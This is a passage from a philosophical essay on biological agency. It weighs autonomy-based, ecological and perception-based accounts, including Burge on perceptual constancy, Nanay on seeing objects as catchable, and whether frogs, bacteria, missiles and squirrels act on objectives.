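Barandiaran and colleagues do not tie norms to metabolism. The processes in a self-maintaining network could also be patterns of brain activity, or habits. A habit prompts its own exercise, and without exercise it fades. They conclude that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. An artificial agent is possible on their view, but a system that merely optimises a function someone else has fixed would not be one. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, applies the same approach to cases ranging from protocells, the simplest cell-like systems, to human autonomy.

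### Agency as a response to affordances

Moreno, Mossio and Barandiaran look for agency in how an organism is put together, while Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda look for it in what the organism does. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda calls these the constitutive and dynamical strategies. He says that a scientifically respectable account of either kind should show where agency belongs in the causal order and that some explanations require it.

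In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), Walsh describes agency as a relation between an organism's goals, its repertoire and its affordances. A goal is a state that the organism reliably reaches or maintains under varying conditions. Its repertoire is the set of responses it can make to those conditions. Affordances, which for Walsh include threats as well as opportunities, depend on both its goals and its repertoire. A fallen log is food to a termite, a hiding place to a salamander and an obstacle to a cyclist. A sugar gradient is an opportunity to feed only for a cell that can both move up it and digest the sugar.

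Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, counts bacteria as agents but denies them cognition, because they lack an open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. A hungry person who learns that the soup is poisoned, or that it belongs to someone else, can see a reason not to eat it, and countless other considerations could also give them a reason. A bacterium responds to sugar as something to eat but cannot take such considerations into account. Fulda places both on a continuum of agency.

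Other ecological theorists give perception a larger role. *What Animals Can Do* (2024) puts perception and action at the core of all biological agency, arguing that animals and their surroundings fit each other too closely for biologists to describe them separately. On that view, a bacterium would have to perceive to act, at least in a loose sense of "perceive".

Because Walsh and Fulda start from behaviour, they don't require closure or the kind of central organ that Pollon failed to find in cells. But a thermostat also reaches a steady state from different starting points and despite disturbances. If that is all a goal is, the thermostat has one, and a cold room is an opportunity to pursue it. The natural reply is that the thermostat's repertoire is tiny, which puts it at or just below the bottom of the continuum.

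Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude a thermostat outright, because its continued existence doesn't depend on the temperature. Their account and the ecological account agree about bacteria but seem to disagree about machines. On the ecological account, a robot with a rich enough repertoire would apparently be an agent even if nothing it did affected its own survival.

### Is there any life without agency?

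Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that all living organisms are agents. By agency they mean an organism's intrinsic activity, which they find in its basic life processes as well as in its behaviour. Part of their case is historical and draws on Jessica Riskin's book *The Restless Clock*. They argue that from the seventeenth century onward, mechanistic thinking obscured the fact that organisms are active of themselves. Some thinkers credited this activity to a divine engineer and others to the mechanics of the parts, but both treated the organism as clockwork set in motion by something else.

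This history might explain why many biologists distrust the word "agency", but it isn't evidence that they are wrong to. Counting the basic life processes as agency, as Rosslenbroich does, also means that agency can't be what distinguishes a spider that walks from one whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The second spider is still digesting and repairing its tissues, so it too shows agency in this sense.

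Barandiaran and colleagues don't count everything that happens to a living system as an action. They deny, for example, that a cell is acting when water seeps into it. They claim that life is sufficient for agency, but only for living systems in conditions that call for regulation. They need this qualification because of cases like the bacterial spore, which can lie dormant for years with almost no detectable metabolism.

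Johannes Jaeger, Walsh and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that no algorithm can fully capture agency, because an algorithm needs a well-defined problem. Someone must first specify the inputs and what counts as a solution. Indefinitely many features of an organism's surroundings might bear on what it should do next, and it has to pick out the few that matter, without that help, before it can calculate anything. They call this process relevance realization.

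A programmer could try to write a rule for picking out the relevant features, but the rule would apply only to features that someone had already thought to list, and choosing what to list raises the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms don't rely on such a rule, because a thing that has to make and repair itself already has concerns, and these determine what is relevant to it. They believe this is as true of bacteria as of people.

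The argument looks weakest for bacteria. *E. coli* has only a few types of receptor for chemotaxis, and these determine in advance which chemicals can affect its swimming. If anything discovered that aspartate was relevant, it was natural selection acting on the cell's ancestors, and biologists simulate the resulting behaviour on ordinary computers. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that biologists supply the simulation with its list of relevant chemicals, and that it covers only a small part of the cell's life. But weather models also leave things out, so incompleteness does not set agency apart. To show that agency is not computational, Jaeger and colleagues need the further premise that running a program could never give a thing concerns of its own. That premise leads back to the argument from precariousness, and the doubt about that argument's last step applies here too.

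### Does an agent have to anticipate?

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that neither life nor goal-directedness is enough. They separate four conditions that they think other theorists run together:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints that make it up, while taking in matter from outside.
- Goal-directedness: its processes tend to keep it viable.
- Agency: it changes its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
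- Open-endedness: it can remake the very variables and norms that define its future viability.

They object that the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues equates agency with robust goal-directedness. They consider this too permissive because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. This criticism seems mistaken, since the definition's conditions already exclude the thermostat, whose standard comes from its owner, and the flame, which regulates nothing. The two papers instead disagree about whether an agent must anticipate.

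A single cell can at least appear to anticipate a change in its surroundings. When *E. coli* enters the gut of a warm-blooded animal, it meets warmth first and a shortage of oxygen later. Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported in 2008 that warming alone leads the bacteria to start turning down genes they use for living with oxygen. The connection weakened when the experimenters bred the bacteria in conditions where warmth went with more oxygen.

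The response prepares the cell for something that has not yet happened. But López-Díaz and Gershenson require the anticipation to be endogenous, meaning that it comes from within the system. The cell's own machinery produces the response, but selection over many generations established the link between warmth and oxygen. The evidence does not show that a single cell can revise that link.

Di Paolo's adaptivity already involves a little foresight. A cell that pumps out salt before the level becomes dangerous is responding to where that level is heading. So the gap between goal-directedness and agency may be narrow, depending on how far ahead agency requires a system to anticipate and whether the system must have learned to do so itself.

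### Does biology need the concept?

In a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that being alive does not make a system an agent. They dispute the claim that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They attribute this claim to Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh, among others.

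In their view, mechanisms and natural selection leave nothing for agency to explain. When a wound heals, signalling molecules coordinate clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. These mechanisms work as well as they do because selection favoured ancestors in which they worked. Adding that the animal has the goal of healing doesn't help experimenters find out why some wounds fail to close.

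DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that the concept yields no testable predictions. A goal can explain behaviour only if researchers can detect it independently of what the system ends up doing. Otherwise, if a stem cell dies instead of maturing, they cannot tell whether death was its goal. Defining a goal as a state that the system reliably reaches does not help, because animals reliably die and heavy objects reliably end up on the ground.

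A defender of the ecological account can answer part of this objection. An animal tries another path to food when one is blocked, but it does not seek another cause of death after escaping one. This test takes a lot of observation to apply, however, and it would still count control devices more sophisticated than a thermostat as agents.

Their objection to self-determination is harder to answer. To test whether one thing causes another, an experimenter changes the first and watches the second. She can delete a protein from a yeast cell or raise the cell's temperature, but she cannot alter the whole cell while leaving its parts alone. So no experiment could show that the whole cell, rather than something in it, brought about a change. This counts against treating the whole organism as an extra cause, but not against Burge's idea that some processes belong to the whole organism and others only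 to a part, since that is a claim about how the parts work together.

Most of the critique does not apply to Moreno and Mossio either. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a cell's parts depend on one another and together keep the cell going. They object only that biologists can explain this without the word "agency".

Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, argues that it is a category error to reject agency because mechanisms account for it. He regards agency as a phenomenon that mechanisms produce, much as they produce photosynthesis, and nobody abandons the concept of photosynthesis because light absorption and electron transfer account for it. He adds that natural selection produces goal-directedness, but citing selection does not explain how goal-directedness works, just as an account of vision that mentioned selection and left out optics would be a poor one.

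DiFrisco and Gawne could agree about the optics, because they think mechanisms explain how a behaviour works. Ball is more persuasive when he argues that describing a separate mechanism for every behaviour of every species might hide what the behaviours have in common. A fox that sees a hare may chase it, stay with its cubs, or judge the hare too far away. Calling each of these choices adaptive doesn't predict which one the fox will make. Ball would like a theory of how organisms combine hunger, danger and circumstance to settle which goal comes first. *Daphnia*, which sinks away from fish unless it is starving, would be a simple case for such a theory.

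Sultan denies that her view involves anything beyond physical processes, and considers it a testable hypothesis that all living things have agency. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy name for an organism's ability to vary its behaviour with its circumstances, which biologists have always recognised. Quanta Magazine, which reports both views and is sympathetic to the idea of agency, concedes that there is not yet a theory that could support a research programme.

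Henry Potter, who has worked on the question with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, thinks researchers should develop measures for different dimensions of agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a set of observable signatures, which they call provisional.

Other defences are more modest. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than one that spells out every step, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. *Mind Everywhere* argues for applying such concepts very widely because they lead to new experiments, but allows that biologists might best explain homeostasis, the regulation of an organism's internal state, without mentioning agency. This concession is awkward for anyone who agrees with Di Paolo that agency starts with this kind of regulation.

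On present evidence, DiFrisco and Gawne are right that agency has no established research programme of its own. But having a research programme is a test of whether a concept is useful to biologists, and a concept could fail that test and still apply to bacteria. Even if biologists stopped using the word "action", a spider that walks would still differ from one whose legs are moved by strings.

The two sides would also disagree about a cell with no ancestors, such as one that chemists assembled from scratch. DiFrisco and Gawne trace the goal-directedness of simple organisms to past selection, so it seems that such a cell would have no goals at first, however well it fed and repaired itself. For Barandiaran and colleagues, it would be an agent as soon as it began to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

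Nobody can yet build such a cell, and building one might not settle the argument. Both sides could predict the same movements but disagree about whether swimming toward sugar counted as getting something right.

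## Does agency begin when perception presents an object as a target?

Several philosophers think that agency changes when animals begin to perceive targets, but they disagree about whether it also starts there. A cat hunting a mouse has a target, and it can land short of the mouse or pounce on a leaf by mistake. When *E. coli* swims toward a chemical it cannot digest, something may have gone wrong for the cell, but it has not made a mistake about any particular thing.

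On the strong version of this idea, nothing acts until it can perceive something as a target, so bacteria and amoebae only react. On the modest version, perceiving targets brings a new kind of agency, but simpler kinds may exist without it.

Burge holds at most the modest version, since he counts amoebae and *Paramecium* as agents although they do not perceive. *Can Animals Share Agency* (2013) also fits the modest version. It distinguishes "propositional agents", who act on judgments, from "perceptual agents", who act on experiences. A person who eats a sandwich because she judges that she should is acting as a propositional agent. Many animals are perceptual agents, and many people are both.

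Bence Nanay (2010), in *Action-oriented Perception*, comes closest to the strong version. He assumes that a bodily movement is an action only if a representational mental state triggers or accompanies it, and he argues that for most actions this state is perceptual. If he is right, a cell that represents nothing never acts. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* attributes to Susan Hurley the view that perception, agency and deliberation are interdependent. On that view, agency could not exist before perception, but perception also depends on a capacity for intentional action, so neither could come first.

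### A constant size from a changing image

Burge's line between sensing and perception depends on perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. Suppose a cat watches a mouse that stands side-on and is 8 centimetres long. The angle θ that the mouse fills at the cat's eye depends on its size s and its distance d:

```
θ = 2 × arctan(s / 2d)
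```

When the mouse runs from 1 metre to 2 metres away, the angle it fills in the cat's view falls from 4.6 degrees to 2.3. If the cat's visual system represents the mouse as 8 centimetres long both times, it has size constancy. The visual system cannot work out the size from the angle alone, because a stag beetle half as long and half as far away fills the same angle.

| Object | Distance | Angle at the eye | Size represented, given constancy |
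|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 8 cm | 1 m | 4.6° | 8 cm |
| Mouse, 8 cm | 2 m | 2.3° | 8 cm |
| Beetle, 4 cm | 1 m | 2.3° | 4 cm |

Burge calls this the underdetermination problem: the same pattern of light could come from many different arrangements of things. The visual system needs some further clue, such as the small difference between the images in the two eyes. From this it can estimate the distance and then recover the size:

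```
s = 2d × tan(θ / 2)
```

A mouse that spans an angle of 2.3 degrees at a distance of 2 metres is 8 centimetres long. If the system wrongly puts the distance at 1 metre, it represents the mouse as 4 centimetres long. The cat is then wrong about the mouse's size, even though the image on its retina is correct and every receptor in the eye may be working normally.

The cat does not do this trigonometry. According to Burge, even its visual system only operates in accordance with such principles, without representing them, as the solar system does with Kepler's laws. The calculation, if it is one, happens in part of the cat, but the resulting perception belongs to the whole animal.

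A mechanism that fired whenever something filled 2.3 degrees of the visual field would only sense. It would treat the distant mouse and the nearby beetle alike, and the nearby mouse differently. A biologist could explain these responses from the light reaching the eye, without calling any state of the mechanism accurate or inaccurate. Burge claims that explanations of perception must refer to accuracy, because they have to explain how a visual system gets things right from ambiguous evidence and why it sometimes gets them wrong.

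Burge and Burge (2022) defend what they call the standard view in vision science, that animals perceive properties of things in their surroundings and not properties of the retinal image. Some of the perceived properties can depend on where the viewer is, such as the angle at which an object faces her. On this view, the cat perceives how long the mouse is and which way it is facing, but not the 2.3 degrees that the mouse's image spans on the retina.

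Accuracy is also different from usefulness. Burge imagines an animal whose predator detectors go off too often, and which grows stronger and more agile from the extra running. Its false alarms help it survive. So accuracy, the standard that perception brings, is not just another natural norm like those that apply to a feeding amoeba.

### From reacting to something to acting on it

In Burge's view, a perception has one element that picks out a particular thing, such as this mouse, and another that attributes properties to it, such as size, shape and location. An animal can therefore represent what it is trying to reach, what is in its way and what threatens it.

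Burge's book *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022) extends this to action. He treats conation (wanting and striving) as one of several primitive capacities related to perception, along with attention, memory and anticipation. One chapter covers perceptual-level conation and the relatively primitive actions that perception guides. He does not count the step from a perception to a state that directs action as inference, since inference requires states with the structure of sentences. The cat perceives the mouse and its location, and hunger or an interest in hunting makes the mouse something to go after. The cat can pounce without first reasoning that there is a mouse there, that it wants a mouse and that it should therefore pounce.

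Burge's materials suggest the following argument for the modest version:

1. Acting on something is different from reacting to a stimulus.
2. To act on a particular thing, an animal must single it out.
3. Perception is the first capacity that singles things out.
4. So once an animal perceives, its actions can fail in new ways, because it can miss its target or be mistaken about what the target is.

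The second step needs the most care, because "singling out" an object has to mean more than ending up in contact with one thing and not another. Some amoebae hunt bacteria by following a chemical that the bacteria give off, and may end up engulfing one particular bacterium. But if another bacterium nearby gives off more of the chemical, the amoeba turns toward that one, and it need not register that its prey has changed. A cat that follows one sparrow through a flock, by contrast, is keeping track of a particular bird.

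The third step depends on the claim in Burge's 2014 article *Perception* that perception is the most primitive kind of representation. If singling something out is a way of representing it, then no capacity simpler than perception could single anything out. Anyone who thinks bacteria have representations would reject this step.

The fourth step is easier to follow if we distinguish two ways a cat can fail to catch a mouse. It can see exactly where the mouse is but slip as it jumps, or it can jump well but misjudge the distance or mistake a leaf for a mouse. An *E. coli* that swims toward an indigestible chemical has not failed in either way, because it hasn't missed the chemical and never took it for food. These new ways of failing are a good reason to say that the cat acts in a way the bacterium cannot.

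They are not a reason to say that the bacterium does not act. The strong version needs a further premise for that, namely that all action is action on a perceived target. Someone who suddenly gets up from her desk and paces around the office is acting, but it is hard to name her target. In an example of Buehler's, a macaque searching the bushes for raspberries is acting before it has seen any. A defender could say that the floor and the bushes are the targets, but then "target" covers almost anything an animal perceives while it moves, including things it would rather avoid.

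### Do animals see things as catchable?

Nanay's argument could supply the missing premise, at least for actions on objects. He calls an object "Q-able" for an agent if she can do Q to it, where Q is an action such as catching, climbing or eating. A tree may be climbable for a woman but not for her dog. More precisely, an object is Q-able for someone at a given time if her attempt would succeed in enough of the possible situations close to the actual one. Nanay distinguishes this from James Gibson's original notion of an affordance, which he takes to concern what a perceiver should do with an object as well as what she can do.

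Nanay first argues that anyone who does Q to an object must represent it as Q-able. Someone who reaches for her coffee cup has to represent her hand arriving at the cup as something she will bring about, not as something she merely predicts. He claims she could not do that unless she represented the cup as reachable, though she need not do so consciously or be able to define "reachable".

Two of Nanay's test cases make this requirement look rather easy to meet. In one, James Bond starts work on a bomb with hundreds of wires, not knowing whether he can defuse it. Nanay replies that Bond still represents the task as not impossible. In the other, a woman leaps into San Francisco Bay because someone has threatened to kill her unless she jumps across it. She knows that she cannot succeed, but Nanay says that her action is only *trying* to jump across, which she does not represent as impossible.

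But failing to represent something as impossible is different from representing it as possible. Nanay himself relies on a similar distinction when he says that people can take for granted that an object won't vanish at their touch, without representing that it won't. Someone reaching for a cup might likewise take for granted that it is within reach.

The second part of Nanay's argument is meant to show that the representation is perceptual. In his example, you are standing behind a sheet of plexiglass that you know is there. Someone on the other side throws a beach ball at you, and you reach out to catch it. If his first point is right, you represent the ball as catchable although you firmly believe that you can't catch it. What we perceive often doesn't change with what we believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

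One might object that reaching for the ball is only a reflex. Nanay gives three reasons to think otherwise:

- You could stop yourself if you really wanted to, as you cannot when a doctor taps your knee.
- The movement does not surprise you as if someone else had started it.
- You would reach differently if you saw the ball coming lower, or saw a tennis ball instead.

Nanay also mentions a patient with unilateral neglect, who failed to notice things on one side. The patient was slow to find objects by their colour but fairly good at finding them by their use. Nanay treats this result as only suggestive.

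The plexiglass example shows that the state is not an ordinary belief, but it does not show that the state is a perception. The state could instead belong to a motor system that prepares a catch whenever a ball approaches, even when plexiglass is in the way. Nanay replies that any non-perceptual representation of the ball as catchable would have to be sensitive to background information, such as whether something is in the way. But a motor system might operate as if nothing were in the way without representing that.

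If his argument succeeds, it strengthens the target thesis in two ways. First, a perceived object would already be a candidate for some action, so the animal wouldn't need to judge separately that the mouse is catchable. Second, every action on an object would involve representing it, which is most of what the strong version of the thesis requires.

Nanay's principle also conflicts with Burge's claim that *Paramecium* acts when it eats, because it implies that *Paramecium* could not eat unless it represented its food as edible. Nanay defends applying the principle to animals by saying that their movements, unlike reflexes, depend on how they represent the world. A predator, for example, turns left because it represents its prey on the left. That is plausible for a cat, but some behaviour is neither a fixed reflex nor guided by a representation. Fulda places the behaviour of bacteria in this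 third category, which Nanay's choice between reflex and representation omits.

The fact that eyes probably evolved because they helped animals to act doesn't by itself support Nanay's view. Drayson, in *What is action-oriented perception?*, separates several claims that are easily confused: that perception is geared to action in its evolutionary history, in its brain mechanisms, in its content or in how it feels. She warns against moving straightforwardly from one claim to another. An eye that evolved to help an animal catch flies might still represent only the flies' size, place and motion.

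### Can seeing something move the perceiver to act?

A cat that has just eaten may watch a mouse it could easily catch and do nothing. So seeing something as catchable does not by itself provide a reason or an impulse to catch it. Sebastian Watzl (2014), in *Perceptual Guidance*, argues that perception sometimes does provide the impulse. He contrasts states that inform, such as beliefs, with states that guide, such as desires and intentions. Philosophers usually place perception in the first group, but he thinks some experiences belong in both.

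Watzl finds the evolutionary argument that perception presents objects as targets inconclusive, and relies instead on examples from human experience. According to the evolutionary argument, a bacterium that swims toward light does not first represent the light and then decide what to do about it, and later perceptual systems could have kept this direct link. But full-blown representation may be what appears when informing and motivating become separate.

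In one example, a piece of chocolate cake is on your counter. You aren't hungry, and you had too much cake last night, but whenever you see it, it looks so appealing that you feel a pull to eat it. In another, an explosion outside the window pulls your attention away from your work. In a third, you hear a band in a town square and your foot starts tapping. Watzl says that such experiences have a felt motivational force, that their function is partly to get you to do something, and that they make what you then do intelligible to you.

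Watzl points out that this goes beyond Nanay's claim, since you could see the cake as edible and feel no inclination to eat it. He also distinguishes guidance from perceiving what one *ought* to do. Someone may judge that she ought to dance and feel no urge to, and perhaps she could even hear the music as calling for a dance and still feel no urge.

The most obvious alternative is that unconscious vision guides the action. Many scientists think that one visual pathway in the brain serves recognition and another serves movement. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger when small discs surround it than when large ones do. An early finding, since disputed, was that people open their fingers equally wide to pick it up in both cases. Watzl accepts that unconscious vision might control how someone swings a hammer or a tennis racket. But it would not explain why you experience the same cake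 differently when it appeals to you and when it doesn't.

Another possibility is that you see the cake and, separately, feel an urge. People have conscious urges, such as a smoker's craving, and emotions can also influence what we do, as when the smell of sour milk disgusts us. Watzl replies that the craving does not seem to come from anything the smoker sees, whereas the cake's appeal is part of how the cake looks.

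The comparison is not quite fair, because a craving can arise when no cigarette is in sight, so it doesn't seem to belong to one. A better comparison would be with the urge a smoker feels on seeing an open packet. That urge also seems to come from the packet, but one could still describe it as an urge caused by seeing the packet.

If Watzl is right, perception could supply both a target and a motive, so an animal could act on what it saw without a separate desire. But his evidence comes from human reports of how things feel, and he claims only that perception sometimes guides action. Burge's separate conative states explain more simply why a well-fed cat doesn't chase a mouse. On this account, the mouse looks the same as before, but the cat is no longer hungry. For Watzl's account to cover this case, the mouse would have to look less inviting after a meal. That may be true, but cats can't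 give the kind of reports Watzl relies on.

Watzl acknowledges a further difficulty, which he calls the integration challenge. A state that informs is accurate or inaccurate, while a state that guides succeeds when the agent does something. The cat's perception would have to be accurate if the mouse is there and succeed only if the cat pounces, and it isn't clear how one state could meet both conditions.

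### Does a frog see a fly?

Frogs snap at almost any small dark thing that moves nearby, including a pellet an experimenter moves past them. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues observed in 1959 that a frog will starve among dead flies if none moves. So it is doubtful that the frog represents a fly. It might represent food or a small moving thing, or only register a dark dot on its retina.

If a frog responds only to a dot in its visual image, it is sensing rather than perceiving. Whether it does more depends on whether it has size constancy, the ability to register an object's real size at different distances. Jörg-Peter Ewert and a colleague reported in 1973 that common toads, which are close relatives of frogs, choose prey by its real size and not just by the angle it fills at the eye, at least over short distances. If frogs do the same, their visual system responds to the size of the distant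 object and not just to the size of its image.

Philosophers who explain representation by biological function may say that the frog represents food. Snapping helped its ancestors only when the dark thing was food, so on this view the frog misrepresents the pellet. Burge would say that this confuses inaccurate perception with an unsuccessful attempt to eat. To explain how the frog sees, a scientist needs to mention size, shape, motion and location, but nothing that distinguishes flies from pellets. The frog may then accurately perceive the pellet as a small moving thing in a particular place, even though it gets no food. Nanay could add that the frog correctly sees the pellet as catchable but wrongly sees it as edible.

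The frog has a target whether its vision represents food or just a small moving thing, because in either case it aims its tongue at something in front of it and can miss. But what its vision represents affects which mistakes it can make. If the frog never represented the pellet as a fly or as food, it hasn't mistaken the pellet for either, though it can still be wrong about the pellet's size or distance. So the fourth step of the argument holds for the frog, but only for mistakes about the few properties its vision represents.

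A related question is whether the frog has to single out one particular fly. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, imagines that someone replaces a fly called Fred with another that looks identical. On the view he attributes to Burge, the swap changes the frog's perception, because that perception was of Fred. Schwarz thinks there are good reasons to say that the frog represents only that some fly or black dot is passing, and he complains that Burge dismisses this option without argument. He also finds Burge's position unstable, because Burge elsewhere describes the content of a perception as a way of presenting something, which could be the same for Fred, the substitute and a hallucinated fly.

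If Schwarz is right, the second step needs rewording. The frog's tongue would hit Fred because Fred was the thing at the place the frog represented, not because the frog represented Fred in particular. Frogs are a poor test of this because the snap is over so quickly. An animal that follows one individual through a crowd gives better evidence that it represents a particular thing. On either view, the frog directs its snap at something outside itself, which the bacterium never does, so the modest version still holds.

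### Is the line between sensing and perception in the right place?

Philosophers disagree about whether constancy separates perception from sensing. Burge says that constancies are certainly enough for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. Schwarz objects that requiring them excludes too much. Burge finds few constancies in smell and taste, so he concludes that these senses are largely not perceptual, and he says much the same of feeling heat or pain. He even denies that honeybees rely on perception when they fly fast along a route, although biologists explain such flights by attributing content to what the bees see.

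Schwarz asks how a smell without content could affect what someone believes, and whether a sense of temperature can't sometimes be wrong about how hot something is. He thinks Burge excludes these cases by stipulation. He adds that Burge doesn't discuss Bayesian models, which treat perception as a best guess from uncertain evidence and use a notion of content that doesn't depend on constancies.

Burge can reply that a definition has to exclude something, and that most sensory systems in nature may work well without representing anything. That reply is reasonable for a bacterium but less convincing for smell, because a dog that follows a scent to a buried bone behaves much as if it had a target. The dog also sees very well, so the modest version doesn't depend on whether smell presents a target. That question would matter for an animal that lived by smell alone.

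Constancy may also be too easy to find. Over a wide range of concentrations, *E. coli* responds similarly to the same proportional rise in an attractant, even though very different amounts are bound to its receptors. The bacterium seems to treat something as the same while the stimulation changes. Burge's definition excludes this example because it requires the animal to *represent* something as the same, but then we need to know what counts as representing before we can identify a constancy. His better answer is that the bacterium is responding to a proportional change in the chemical at its surface, and not to a property of a separate object, such as the length of a mouse.

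Gibson's followers doubt that even size constancy requires representation. A mouse standing on a floor of 2-centimetre tiles covers four of them whether it is 1 metre away or 2. The light contains a reliable sign of the mouse's size, and an animal could respond to that sign without estimating a distance. This works as long as the tiles are all the same size. If the distant ones are only 1 centimetre wide, the mouse covers eight of them, and an animal relying on the tiles would treat the mouse as 16 centimetres long instead of 8.

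Such errors happen in an Ames room, whose far wall slopes away without appearing to, so that a person in one corner looks like a giant beside a person in the other. To explain this, a psychologist has to compare how tall the people look with how tall they are. This supports Burge's use of accuracy in explaining vision, but it doesn't show that the boundary between perception and sensing is sharp. If the transition is gradual, acting on targets emerges gradually too, and the modest version would describe a difference of degree.

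### The body, the hidden prey and the missile

The philosopher Caleb Liang has raised the possibility that representing one's own body comes before perceiving other things. This is somewhat plausible. To catch a ball, you need to know where it is in relation to your hand, which seems to require knowing where your hand is.

Research on optic ataxia suggests the same conclusion. People with this disorder, caused by brain damage, can recognise objects but reach for them inaccurately. Nanay attributes this to errors in the perceptual states that guide action, which he now calls pragmatic representations. *On the immediate mental antecedent of action* (2022) objects that he also has to explain why the errors occur, and cites evidence that optic ataxia impairs the representation of the space around the body. If so, seeing an object as reachable depends on representing that space as well as the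 object.

Burge can say that locating things in relation to the body doesn't require representing the body, just as a photograph shows a scene from one position without showing the photographer. Locating things this way may be enough for a frog, whose tongue starts from the same place each time, but it is less clear that it is enough for an animal with long, jointed limbs.

Information about the body can also guide movement in something that hardly seems to be an agent. In a 1980 experiment, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman put an irritant on the foreleg of frogs whose spinal cords they had disconnected from their brains. The frogs wiped it off with a hind leg and adjusted the wipe to the position of the foreleg. Few people would say that the frogs were acting. If this is only sensing, then body information could come first without representation coming first. If instead a spinal cord can represent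 the body, then constancy is not enough to show that the *animal* perceives. The second possibility is more troubling for Burge, whose account requires perceptions to belong to the whole individual.

Hunting spiders present a different problem, because they often lose sight of their prey on the way to it. Schwarz argues that the spider must still represent where the prey is, and that Burge has to call this perception because he allows spiders no other kind of representation. That is a fair criticism of *Origins of Objectivity*. But in *Perception: First Form of Mind*, Burge also recognises primitive forms of memory and anticipation that do not amount to thought. The spider could remember the prey's location in much the same form as it saw it. On this view, a target doesn't have to stay in view throughout the action, but the animal must have perceived it or something connected with it.

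A heat-seeking missile also follows a particular object, changes course when the object does, and can miss. The simplest kind poses little threat to Burge's account, because it steers by the direction of a heat source and an engineer can explain its course without calling any of its states true or false. *Burge on Perception and Representation* reports that he says much the same about a thermometer. We could treat the mercury as representing the temperature, but we wouldn't need to do that to explain why it stands where it does.

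Engineers can build devices that do more than a thermometer. Suppose a missile estimates an aircraft's distance, works out the aircraft's size as it approaches, and uses the result to tell the aircraft from a decoy. The missile would have something very like size constancy, and it could mistake a decoy for an aircraft. If constancy is sufficient for perception, and perceiving a target is sufficient for agency, the missile is an agent. Most people who hold the target thesis would want to avoid this conclusion.

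They could deny that the missile perceives, arguing that perception belongs to a whole individual with activities of its own, such as feeding and escaping. Or they could grant that it perceives but deny that perceiving a target makes it act. Either way, something other than the perceived target has to explain why the cat is an agent and the missile isn't. That explanation can come from an account of simpler agency, such as Burge's account of primitive agency or the idea that an agent has needs. This is compatible with the modest version but not with the strong one, on which there is no simpler agency for perception to build on.

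## Does having an objective require a perspective?

A missile's course tends toward hitting an aircraft, so the missile has a goal. It is less clear whether the missile has an objective, meaning a goal of its own, since perhaps only the people who launched it want the aircraft destroyed. Many philosophers would say that a hunting cat differs from the missile because the cat has a perspective. But "perspective" has at least four meanings, and the arguments that an objective requires a perspective do not all use the same one.

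### Four things called a perspective

Suppose a squirrel sits on a garden wall, looking for a nut it buried last week. From there, the oak is to its left and the rose bush is below. It remembers the nut as being under the rose bush, but a jay took it yesterday. The nut matters to the squirrel, unlike the watering can. There may also be something it is like for the squirrel to look at the garden and feel hungry.

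The squirrel then has a spatial perspective, a representational one, an evaluative one and perhaps a conscious one. Something else might have one of these without the others:

| Perspective | What it is | What might have it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A position from which an individual perceives things | A security camera, if recording counts as perceiving |
| Representational | A way of representing things that can leave features out or get them wrong | A weather-forecasting program |
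| Evaluative | A standpoint from which things matter | A bacterium, if starving is bad for it |
| Conscious | Experience of the world | A person in deep meditation, if experience can lack all content |

Because people have all four, it is easy to argue for one and then draw a conclusion about another.

### Pursuing something that is not there

The squirrel jumps down and digs under the rose bush. Digging there cannot get it the nut, so the nut's real location does not explain the digging. The natural explanation is that the squirrel wants the nut and takes it to be there. From cases like this, one can argue that an objective requires a representational perspective:

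1. An individual can pursue an objective in a way that has no chance of reaching it.
2. What makes the behaviour a pursuit of that objective is then how the individual takes things to be, not how they are.
3. To take things to be a certain way, rightly or wrongly, is to have a representational perspective.
4. So an objective requires a representational perspective.

A perspective can also leave things out. A guest at a party may talk to the host for ten minutes without realizing who he is, then go off to look for him. Someone who tracked only their positions would conclude that she had already found him.

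Some misdirected movements don't need this kind of explanation. *E. coli* can swim toward an indigestible chemical without taking it for food. One difference is that a mistaken view can be corrected. If the squirrel had watched the jay dig up the nut, it might have left the rose bush alone. Nothing that happens to the bacterium would count as finding out that the chemical is useless.

Step 4 goes further than the earlier steps, which concern only objectives that an individual pursues by mistake. A system might hold a goal that it could fail to reach but could not be mistaken about. If "objective" meant a represented goal, the conclusion would be true by definition. The conclusion is interesting only if a system might hold a goal without representing it, and the argument does not rule that out.

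The argument also doesn't depend on consciousness or on anything mattering to the system. A robot vacuum cleaner with an outdated map may keep heading for a doorway that a bookcase now blocks. If the map is a representation, the robot has all the perspective the argument requires, even though a dirty carpet is no worse for the robot than a clean one.

### Whose objective is it?

The human body keeps its blood sugar within narrow limits, but few people have that as an objective, and many have never heard of it. Even a represented goal can belong to a part of a person, such as the finger positions her motor system computes when she picks up an apple. An objective has to belong to the individual, and one might argue that only something with a perspective can have an objective of its own.

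Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics of Freedom* (2012) suggests such an argument. For Steward, an agent is a creature that can move its body and settle for itself some of what its body does. It must also be a centre of some form of subjectivity and a subject of at least rudimentary states such as wanting, trying and perceiving. These states belong in the first place to whole creatures. It is the squirrel that wants the nut, not a region of its brain. Any want therefore implies a subject who has it.

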